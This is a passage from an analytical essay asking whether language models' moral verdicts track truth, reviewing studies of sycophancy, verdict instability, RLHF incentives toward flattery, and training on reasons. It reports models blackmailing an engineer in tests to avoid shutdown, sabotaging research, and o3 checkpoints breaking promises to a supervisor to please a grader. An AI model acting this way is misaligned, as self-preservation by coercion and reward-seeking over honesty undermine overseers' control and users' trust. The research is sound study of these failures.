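These results for political topics are hard to interpret, because the judge's instructions count words such as "some," "many" and "might" as possible weasel words, and an answer about immigration may be less accurate without them. People also disagree about which replies contain each fault. The researchers had 1,200 participants judge replies to 30 scenarios, with ten people for each combination of reply and fault. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among participants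 was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering, and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority means little when people agree barely more often than chance. In a follow-up, 300 people read the judge's reasoning first and then agreed with it about 90% of the time, though Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them.

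The two models whose index rose are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones. The study reports high index scores for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the assistant scenarios, 0.952 and 0.987. But this analysis used only scenarios in which the prompt had told the model something unfavorable, such as that a fund was risky, and checked whether the reply disclosed it. The model should have assigned a high probability to nearly all of these statements, which leaves little variation in $p$ for the claims to correlate with. The correlations printed beside the scores, −0.48 and −0.13, would also give an index of 0.52 and 0.87, so at least one set of numbers contains an error. The shopping result shows that a certain kind of training can detach a model's claims from its probabilities, but not how detached they are in a current chatbot.

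### Six moral statements

Liang and colleagues did not compute the index for moral verdicts, but it could be done. Suppose a researcher picks six statements, measures $p$ for each, and then has the model discuss them with a pig farmer who cares for her elderly mother at home. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Statement | $p$ | Claims that follow $p$ | Claims that please the farmer | $p$ if it shifts toward the farmer's views |
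|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise to a child out of laziness is wrong | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Factory farming is wrong | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Keeping a lost wallet is wrong | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Lying to a dying parent is wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Eating eggs is wrong | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Moving a parent into a care home is wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the model affirms the three statements with the highest probabilities and denies the rest, $\mu_1$ is 0.8 and $\mu_0$ is 0.3. The standard deviation of $p$ is about 0.263 and $q$ is 0.5, so

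$$r = \frac{0.8 - 0.3}{0.263} \times 0.5 \approx 0.95$$

and the index is about 0.05. It does not reach zero because the claims have only two values while $p$ has six.

Now suppose the model says what the farmer would like to hear. It affirms the statements with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 and denies those with 0.8 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.55, so $r$ is 0 and the index is 1. Half of the claims are still consistent with $p$, about as many as if the model had flipped a coin. A reader who saw only the remarks about promises, wallets and eggs would have no reason to suspect anything.

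### What the index misses

The index detects the model that flatters the farmer only if her views don't change $p$. Suppose she mentions her views early in the conversation and the researcher measures $p$ later, after it has shifted to the values in the last column. The correlation between $p$ and the claims that please her is then about 0.98, so the index is about 0.02, which is lower than the score of the model that ignored her views.

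Such shifts are plausible. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-5 tasks designed to change its stated beliefs on safety questions and moral dilemmas. Its stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% in one setting and 72.7% in another, and its behavior shifted by 40.6% and 43.3%. A stated belief is not the same as $p$, but $p$ is unlikely to stay the same when the model's answers to direct questions change that much.

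If the researcher measured $p$ before the farmer spoke, a model that changed its verdict because she made a good point would look like a bullshitter. If she explained that her mother has dementia and is terrified of strangers, it would be reasonable for the model to raise its probability that a care home would be wrong for her mother. The index cannot distinguish learning from flattery because it does not show why $p$ changed.

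The index is also undefined when a model makes the same claim about every statement, because either $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$ then has no values to average. A chatbot that condemned six obvious atrocities would get no score, although almost anyone would have given the same answers. When a model declines to commit itself, there is no $y$ to record, and leaving such answers out can make the model look better than it is. For example, a chatbot might get an excellent score if it followed $p$ on promises and wallets, where nobody objects, but said "people disagree about this" whenever a claim might annoy the farmer.

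A larger gap is that the index does not test what $p$ is based on. Bhatia and colleagues found that the opinions a small model expresses depend heavily on the opinions in its fine-tuning examples. If the 0.8 for factory farming merely reflects how many fine-tuning examples condemned it, a model that always asserted what it found probable would still get a nearly perfect score. To find out whether a model's verdict depends on whether the act is wrong, researchers have to change the case and see whether the verdict changes.

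### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues argue in a February 2026 *Nature* paper that existing tests cannot distinguish moral competence from an imitation of it. This is partly because the training text already contains the standard test questions and what people have written about them, so a model could answer correctly without understanding the moral issues.

A paper co-written by Joshua May proposes testing models with unfamiliar questions that penalize guessing, according to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Moore and Gottlieb give such a case in their lecture notes, *Moral evaluations*. A man and his wife want a child, but he is infertile and does not know it. His father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved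 knows and consents. Either way, the child will be the husband's half-sibling. A model that had only learned to condemn whatever resembles incest might condemn both, while one that responded to deceit and consent would treat them differently.

They also want researchers to vary many details of each case, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. We can call a model reasons-sensitive if its verdict changes with the party but not with the day. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that answered "wrong" to every case would also ignore the day. The wording and format should vary too, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future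 ones might be.

Haas and colleagues point out that moral norms differ between cultures, a difficulty that better test design can't remove. If a model changes its verdict when the family in a scenario moves from Oslo to Lagos, it might be responding to a relevant fact or to a stereotype, and the test's designer has to decide which.

Few studies come near this standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared the models' verdicts with some reference answer, often the opinions of paid online workers. Only 41% checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information, as a chatbot would have to before judging whether a parent may lock a four-year-old in her room. None tested whether the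 reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

Nearly all the papers also used tidy cases that mention little besides the relevant facts, so they do not show whether a model would notice those facts among other details. Snoswell and colleagues compare using such cases to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the rest. Outside a test, a man who asks whether he should move his mother into a care home may write three paragraphs about the cost and mention only in passing that she has begged him not to.

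One proposal is to test whether a model is reasonable instead of comparing its verdicts with reference answers. Its proponents think reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is seldom a single correct verdict to compare with. A reasonable agent's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, its justifications are adequate, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. Most of the recent experiments test only whether models treat similar cases alike.

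### Rewording the case

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote each post in 11 ways and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decide whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also decline to give a verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

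Small irrelevant edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. That is no more than noise, since the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when given the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Adding a sentence meant to sway the verdict, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing," flipped 10.8%.

The point-of-view figure is the most worrying, though it overstates the problem somewhat. A reader may reasonably trust a neutral account more than a narrator's account of his own quarrel, even when both list the same events. The rewriting also removed the forum's vocabulary, which a model may have learned to associate with verdicts in the narrator's favor.

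When narrators justified themselves, the share of verdicts against them rose slightly across all the posts, so the models were not simply siding with whoever sounded sure of himself. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Most of the models blamed no one, but when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. A person might also find that sentence irritating, but it doesn't change what he did to his girlfriend.

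The format of the request mattered more than most changes to the story. When the models had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the story, as they would from an ordinary user, the verdict differed in 55% of cases. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many answers offered sympathy and practical advice instead of a verdict. The 55% figure is rough, because another model sorted these free-form replies into categories and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of a sample. Still, it suggests that chatbots are much less likely to tell a user she was wrong in a quarrel than to say so when a researcher asks for a verdict on the same quarrel.

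Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on ten pairs of reworded dilemmas. Every model gave both wordings the same verdict in at least nine pairs, with or without extended reasoning. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A yes-or-no verdict also has fewer ways to change than a choice among five options. Still, the result is some evidence that a model's moral verdicts don't depend mainly on phrasing.

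Madur also asked each model which ethical theory its verdict reflected. In all five models, turning on extended reasoning changed this label more often than the verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the label changed in 9% of the scenarios and the verdict in 1%. This gives little reason to think that the theory a chatbot names led to its verdict. It doesn't necessarily mean that the verdicts are arbitrary, since people also use different theories to defend the same conviction.

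A model's moral answers can also become more consistent without its judgment improving. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded the arguments that the model itself judged best. On difficult dilemmas outside the training set, reversing the order of the two options changed 14.3% of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But when the model was given each person's account of the same everyday conflict, it told both people they were in the right about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3%). It also accepted users' framing of their problems slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its answers had fewer caveats and used "must" more often, so a reader might well have found them more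 convincing.

### Pushing back

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used 240 short first-person moral stories to test how eleven recent models respond when a user disagrees with their verdict. They replayed a conversation in which the model had already given a verdict, added one line from the user, and asked for the verdict again. In a control version, they deleted the user's line and kept everything else the same. The difference between the two versions shows how much the line changed the verdicts, beyond how much they would vary anyway.

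When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini's verdicts flipped 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. The increase was 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 5. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without stating an opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest increase, at 21.7 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 15.2, while GPT-5-mini's was only 4.7. Across ten of the models, there was practically no correlation between yielding to an opinion and yielding to a challenge. A single sycophancy score would therefore be of little use in predicting how a model will behave in a particular argument.

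Most of the stories were easy for the models, so the average effect of an opposing opinion understates its effect on hard ones. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict 21 times before applying any pressure. The opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where at least four of those verdicts differed from the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. It moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 91.7 points on the ten stories that divided the model in this way, and by 17.5 points on stories where the model had been unanimous. There were so many unanimous stories that they accounted for about half of Sonnet 5's total movement.

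Whether flipping is a fault depends on whether the first verdict was right. Kim and Flanigan (2026) tried to account for this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. They told nine mostly older models that experts or most people favored a certain answer, without giving reasons, and compared how often the suggestion corrected a wrong answer with how often it overturned a right one. On factual questions, the models accepted 40.2% of the helpful suggestions and 31.8% of the misleading ones, and the ratio of the two rates averaged 1.58 across models. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, and the average ratio was 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can use correctness to filter social pressure on factual questions but not moral ones.

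Chance-level accuracy could explain this result without supporting the charge of bullshit. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance on two-option questions. The split between answers counted as right and wrong was therefore effectively random, so pressure would succeed about equally often on both, whatever the models were doing. The factual results fit this explanation, since the weakest model, which got only 53.0% of the factual questions right, had a ratio of 1.05 there too. A fair test would need moral questions that the models mostly get right.

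Huang and Zhang avoided the problem by adding arithmetic questions with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the arithmetic. The share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to at least 70% under four of the six polite lines, and most of those replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave in without recalculating, and when faced with an opposing opinion it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. The two models can have similar flip rates even though only Sonnet 4.6 often rechecked its answers when challenged.

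### Unreliable or indifferent?

People are inconsistent about morality too. If inconsistency alone proved indifference to the truth, most people's moral opinions would be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture notes quote a student who wonders whether humans could meet the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models.

How often a verdict changes matters less than what makes it change. A magistrate who fines one shoplifter on Monday and lets off another on Friday for much the same offense is unreliable. A second magistrate gives whatever sentence the people in the public gallery seem to want. His sentences might vary less than the first magistrate's, if the same people come every week, but he is the one who is indifferent to what the shoplifters deserve.

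By this test, much of the instability in the experiments is ordinary unreliability. The verdict flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva got by changing the weather in a case went in all directions, as random errors would. In both their study and Huang and Zhang's, verdicts were least stable on cases the model was already unsure about, where a careful person would also waver. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked at the written reasoning of three models that reason before they answer. When one model stopped to reconsider a case, the others reconsidered the same case 85.2% of the time. Something about the case itself seems to prompt the hesitation. That is hard to reconcile with complete indifference, although the verdicts on those cases were less stable across formats.

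GPT-5-mini's response to an opposing opinion looks more like the second magistrate's. The user gave no argument, and the verdict moved toward the user. One defense is that an opinion is evidence. People often become less sure when a sensible friend disagrees, and GPT-5-mini hardly moved on arithmetic, where it could check the answer. But someone who treated the user's opinion as evidence would presumably give it more weight when the user was more confident, and Huang and Zhang found that the effect did not grow steadily with stated confidence. This defense also works poorly for the Gemma model, which nearly half the time told both parties to a quarrel that they were right. Each party's opinion may be evidence, but a judge who knows that narrators favor themselves should not side with both so often.

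Claude Opus 5's refusal to change its answer doesn't prove concern for the truth either. Someone who has thought hard about factory farming may ignore a stranger who disagrees without giving a reason, but so may someone repeating a slogan. If they then learn that the meat came from a cow that died of old age, only the first person will reconsider. The pressure experiments and most of the rewording didn't change the facts, so they provide good evidence of whether models keep their verdicts when they should, but very little evidence of whether models change them when they should.

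Unlike the indifferent magistrate, the unreliable one also looks for a difference between the cases when someone shows her both files, and if she finds none, she admits that she got one of them wrong. Researchers could test a model the same way by pointing out that it accepts for pigs what it condemns for dogs. It might reply that dogs are companions. Snoswell and colleagues observe that a justification has value only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases, so researchers should next ask, in a fresh conversation, about a pet pig, and then about a stray dog that nobody has ever owned.

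## Does training give a model concern for moral accuracy?

If a chatbot gave consistent verdicts about farmed pigs, pet pigs and stray dogs, the most likely explanation would be its training. This suggests a reply to the charge of bullshit. A model that only predicts text may be indifferent to truth, but developers then reward good answers and penalize bad ones, so the resulting model in effect cares about getting things right, whether or not it feels anything. Gunkel and Coghlan make a version of this reply when they point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth.

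Anyone who applies the reply to moral opinions has to show that training rewards right moral answers, or at least a good way of reaching them, and that the model has learned this and not something else that earns the same reward.

### What "concern" could mean in a machine

Caring "in effect" could mean that training selected for correct answers. Multiplication tables on classroom walls are also selected for correctness, because teachers throw out copies with misprints. But a table doesn't check whether an answer is correct when a child looks it up.

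It could also mean that something in the model assesses whether the act is wrong before the model gives a verdict, and that the result determines the verdict. This is close to what Fisher requires. An assessment can be bad, as when someone consults a horoscope before every decision.

Concern for moral accuracy could also mean that the model is disposed to revise its verdict when someone gives it a better reason, and to keep it when someone merely complains. A juror who votes on a gut feeling can still have this disposition if she changes her vote when another juror points out that the witness could not have seen the car.

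Selection defends the developers against the charge of bullshit better than it defends the model, because premise 2 of the reconstructed argument is about the process behind a particular opinion, and selection is only indirect evidence about that process. Frankfurt complained that Pascal was not even trying to get it right. Trying seems to require assessing what one says, or at least being willing to revise it when someone objects. A model that did both would have most of what Frankfurt found missing in Pascal's remark.

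### What each stage rewards

A model learning to predict text is scored on how well it predicts the writer's next word. After "Factory farming is," the best prediction may be "cruel" in an animal-welfare newsletter and "efficient" in a trade magazine for pig farmers. The model's score therefore improves if it can infer who is writing and what such a person would write next. This takes some grasp of moral reasoning, since it is hard to predict the end of a good philosophy paper without following the argument, but following a bad argument to its bad conclusion improves the score just as much.

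*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a model falls back on what it learned in this first stage. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent a shutdown. The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, had not covered situations where the model uses tools and acts on its own. Claude seemed to treat the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and to continue it as an AI in such a story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training a base model on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A larger mixture of such stories and documents about Claude's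 constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model's behavior seems to have depended a good deal on which character the text suggested, which has no bearing on whether blackmail is wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning also rewards imitation, but of examples that the developers have chosen. RLHF rewards whatever raters prefer, and the reward model gets no information about whether a rater chose an answer because she thought it was right or because it sounded kind.

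Training on written principles rewards a model for answers that fit those principles, and the grader is usually another model. This training favors correct moral opinions to the extent that the principles are right and the grader applies them well.

Training on checkable problems in mathematics and programming is the only kind that selects directly for correct answers, and none of those answers are moral judgments. This training might still help indirectly, because a model that has learned to look for mistakes in a proof before committing to it might do the same with an argument about factory farming. But the model might instead learn to look for whatever the grader checks.

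### A flattering answer and a candid one

RLHF can favor flattery. Suppose a father asks a model whether it was wrong to read his teenage daughter's diary. One answer is "You did it because you love her, and any parent would understand." Another is "I think it was wrong, because nothing you describe suggests she was in danger." If raters prefer the flattering answer 60 to 40, training pushes the model toward it.

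Developers usually fit the reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here the gap is $\ln(60/40) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. With $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting probabilities and $\pi(y)$ for the new ones, the penalized score that RLHF maximizes is, for a single question,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

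At the maximum, the expression in brackets must have the same value for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer with a lower value to one with a higher value would increase the total. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the model was equally likely to give either answer before RLHF, the odds in favor of flattery afterward are $\exp(0.405/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 58 to 1, so the model gives the candid answer less than 2% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, the same as among the raters. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer. This would also happen if the majority preferred candor, because the formula has no term for truth or flattery.

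If the developers subtract 0.5 from the score of any insincere answer, including the flattering one, the gap becomes −0.095. The odds of the flattering answer fall to about 0.39 to 1, so the candid answer appears about 72% of the time. Any penalty larger than 0.405 would make the candid answer more likely than the flattering one.

But the developers need some way to recognize insincerity. Suppose the flattering answer comes in two equally common versions, one blatant and one subtle, and the penalty applies only to the blatant one. The overall odds of flattery are then $0.5 \times 57.7 + 0.5 \times 0.39$, or about 29 to 1. That is half the odds without the penalty, but more than 99% of the remaining flattering answers are the subtle kind, which is harder to notice.

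Real training only approximates this maximum, and real raters see far more than two answers. But Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, which was trained for immediate customer satisfaction, changed much as the formula predicts.

### "Truth carries no gradient"

*The Polite Liar* generalizes this worry. It counts an assertion as bullshit when it is governed by the impression it makes on the audience rather than by evidence. The paper argues that RLHF meets this condition by design, because raters mark down refusals and admissions of uncertainty, and models learn to answer confidently whether or not they know. In a 2024 exchange, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. It answered 3:47 PM, and said that it had no access to the time only after the user objected. The paper concludes that in such a system "truth carries no gradient." The gradient is the direction in which a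 training step adjusts the model's parameters, so the claim is that making an answer truer without changing its tone or fluency does not increase its reward.

*The Polite Liar*'s claim that training doesn't reward truthfulness is too strong for ordinary facts, because raters do mark down the factual errors they notice. The paper also cites work in which rewarding "I don't know" made models more truthful, though users found them less helpful. Developers can therefore train for truthfulness if they accept that loss in perceived helpfulness. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it presents no new data on how often raters reward confident errors.

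If two equally warm and fluent answers disagree about whether factory farming is wrong, raters will tend to prefer the one they agree with, so the moral verdict affects the reward. Training therefore pushes the model toward the raters' opinion, and toward the truth only insofar as the raters are right. Today's raters would push it toward the right view of slavery, but many raters in 1750 would have pushed it just as firmly toward the wrong one.

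There is some evidence that preference scores are a poor guide to ethics. Kutasov and colleagues wanted training transcripts of an AI behaving well under temptation. They tried choosing them by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in RLHF, but this worked worse than asking a language model to exclude the transcripts in which the AI gave in. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about good behavior in such situations.

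### Grading without an answer key

The underlying difficulty is still that moral questions have no agreed answers. Greater intelligence would not remove this difficulty because, as OpenAI argues, intelligence alone does not determine which ethical tradeoffs to make.

Yet philosophy teachers grade ethics essays without knowing which ethical theory is true, and a grader can likewise check parts of a moral answer without an answer key. It can check the facts in an answer about eggs, such as how much space each hen has, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the question is about a father who read his daughter's diary, it can check whether the answer overlooked the daughter's age or what her father was afraid of, and whether a mother who read the diary would get the same verdict.

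Admitted uncertainty is harder to grade. Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain, but nobody can count how many of the moral verdicts a model gives with 70% confidence are right. *The Polite Liar* argues that calibration is insufficient even for facts, because a model can assign 70% to an answer and still state it as if it were certain. It proposes dividing how confident an answer sounds by how well the evidence supports it, with a ratio near 1 as the goal, but acknowledges that measuring the support is technically difficult. One measure it suggests is overlap with authoritative sources, which in ethics would mostly show how many authors agree.

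A grader could instead compare an answer's confidence with how consistently the model gives that answer. If the model gives the answer that the father was wrong in seven runs out of ten, the grader can reward "I lean toward thinking it was wrong" over "It was clearly wrong." This would make "I think" a more accurate description of the model, but it wouldn't make the verdict more likely to be right.

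Under this kind of grading, two essays that reach opposite conclusions about eating eggs get the same mark if both have true premises, sound reasoning and suitable caution. In such cases, the truth of the conclusion doesn't affect training. But someone who reasons carefully about eggs and reaches the wrong conclusion is mistaken, not bullshitting. If training produced this kind of reasoning in a model, and the reasoning determined the model's verdict, premise 2 would be false.

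The greater danger is that graders reward arguments that only look well reasoned. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a small model for the arguments it judged best itself, its arguments became more emphatic but no more perceptive. A grader who reads only the finished essay can't tell whether the argument led to the verdict or was added afterward. To find out, the grader would have to change a premise and see whether the conclusion changed. Developers could train models on pairs of cases that differ in one fact, for example by adding that the daughter had talked about suicide the week before her father opened the diary. Most people would agree that this matters, but they would agree less about whether it matters that he pays for her phone. Someone would have to decide that before training could reward either answer.

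### What the developers ask for

Developers' documents give some indication of what they try to reward. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked models to answer most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by presenting laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance." The exceptions were fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery, which models were to call wrong. The company has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Graders can check premises more easily than any other part of a moral answer.

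A model that follows the neutrality rule voices few moral opinions, so it gives critics little to call bullshit. But the sample answers in the October version show that the rule still allowed answers open to that criticism. To the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?", OpenAI accepted "I don't have any opinions on that" as the start of a good answer. That claim may be false if the model's answers consistently lean one way. If a business building on the model had instructed it to oppose affirmative action, OpenAI approved an unqualified "No," followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction, and warned that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies.

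The charge of bullshit fits that last answer very well. The model's opposition to affirmative action doesn't depend on whether affirmative action is wrong, although the business may sincerely believe that it is. A press secretary also says what her employer wants, but reporters know who employs her. Another sample answer was just as arbitrary but was not bullshit. When a user insisted that the model pick a side in an unnamed debate, the model's approved reply was that it was flipping an imaginary coin, which had landed on yes. This is arguably more candid than "I think yes" would have been, since language models sample their words at random.

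The sample answers also gave moral permission more readily than moral criticism. One told a user that it was perfectly okay to enjoy reading erotica with his wife if they both enjoyed it, which is a moral opinion too. But an answer that called adopting a shelter dog the better choice counted as a violation because its moralistic tone "might alienate" people with valid reasons for going to a breeder. This objection is partly about accuracy, since it mentions valid reasons, but it is also about the impression the answer makes, which *The Polite Liar* accuses RLHF of rewarding.

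Other commitments support the opposite conclusion. The October version described a good assistant as a firm sounding board, willing to disagree with the user. OpenAI also says that it does not intend to optimize answers for revenue, or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. If it keeps to this, it differs from the call-center manager who tells his staff to say whatever keeps customers on the line.

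Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published in January 2026. It wants Claude to be a good and wise agent that holds to high standards of honesty and uses judgment where people are uncertain or disagree about morality. The previous constitution listed separate principles, but the new one explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic thinks a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to exercise good judgment in new situations. For now, Anthropic ranks safety above ethics, so Claude should not undermine human oversight even when its own moral judgment favors doing so, because, the company says, training may have left Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This precaution implies that Anthropic cares whether Claude's moral judgment is good.

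These documents are evidence of the companies' aims, but only weak evidence of what the models learned. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and behave differently in situations training did not cover.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it helps to train a model on reasons as well as good behavior. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it gave in 22% of the time on average. After they trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, the rate fell only to 15%.

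Next, the researchers generated transcripts under extra instructions, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI resisted in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its actions. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the AI gave advice. The AI itself faced no temptation. Three million tokens of this data brought the rate to about 1%, while scenarios that resembled the test took 85 million tokens to do the same. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

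This is the best evidence that training can give a model more than a set of approved verdicts. A model that had only memorized "don't blackmail engineers" would have learned nothing relevant from advising users about their own problems. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on scenarios like those in the test. Direct training on such scenarios generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

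The models' written reasoning also changed. In one example from before training, a model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from serving American interests. After training on the advice, a model in the same position compared five options and rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of the engineer's privacy. Both passages include moral considerations, but the model's action agrees with them only in the second. Two excerpts can't show that these considerations caused the decision, though the drop in the overall rate makes this more plausible.

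Still, almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so these tests do not show whether a model would attend to the relevant considerations on a question that divides people. Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between a model's answers when they asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think." The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, and they interpret it as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character described in the constitution. Users therefore have some reason to be careful when a model says "I think," because it may be giving the opinion of a character it can describe but does not fully embody.

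### Aiming at the grader

A model might also give approved answers because it has learned to work out what its grader approves of. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what they intend for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty; in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The researchers used training rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

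Both copies then faced a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a set of coding tests, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over the run, while the balance between other authorities changed comparatively little.

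The promise and the task were the same for both copies, and a grader's taste does not affect whether it is wrong to break a promise. So the late checkpoint acted on what the grader wanted rather than on whether breaking the promise was wrong. The copy that kept its promise 91% of the time would have looked trustworthy to anyone who did not know about the other copy, much as Frankfurt's counterfeit looks like the real thing.

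This result casts doubt on the claim that rewarding correct answers instills concern for truth. When a mathematics problem has a reliable grader, correct answers are also the ones that satisfy the grader, so the reward gives a model no reason to aim for correctness rather than the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to track the grader to grow as developers do more of this training, because it works in many different tasks. If a model brought that habit to ethics, where the grader is less reliable, it would aim for whatever the grader rates highly.

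The finding has limits. Users never had access to these checkpoints, and safety training may change the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also note that it can vary with context, so a model's answers might depend on graders during coding tasks and on what satisfies users in an ordinary chat. The finding also concerns breaking a promise, which is an action, while the charge here is about opinions. Researchers could test opinions with the same method by giving one copy of a released model documents about a grader that likes condemnations of factory farming, and another copy documents about a grader that dislikes them. If the model's verdict is based on what happens to the pigs, both copies should give the same one.

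### Approved verdicts and moral upbringing

A model could pass that test and still be a conformist of another kind, adopting whatever values its developer's document describes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents had discussed. This makes it easier for developers to choose a model's values, but it isn't evidence that the model checks whether they chose well.

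Children are conformists at first too. They learn that hitting is wrong from adults who praise and scold them, long before they can explain why, and children raised in different religions may apply the same rules differently. We begin to think that a girl cares about right and wrong when her behavior no longer depends on approval. She keeps a promise to her brother even though nobody would find out if she broke it. Later she applies what she was taught in ways that nobody rewarded, such as asking her father, who always says that lying is wrong, why he lied to her grandmother about liking a scarf.

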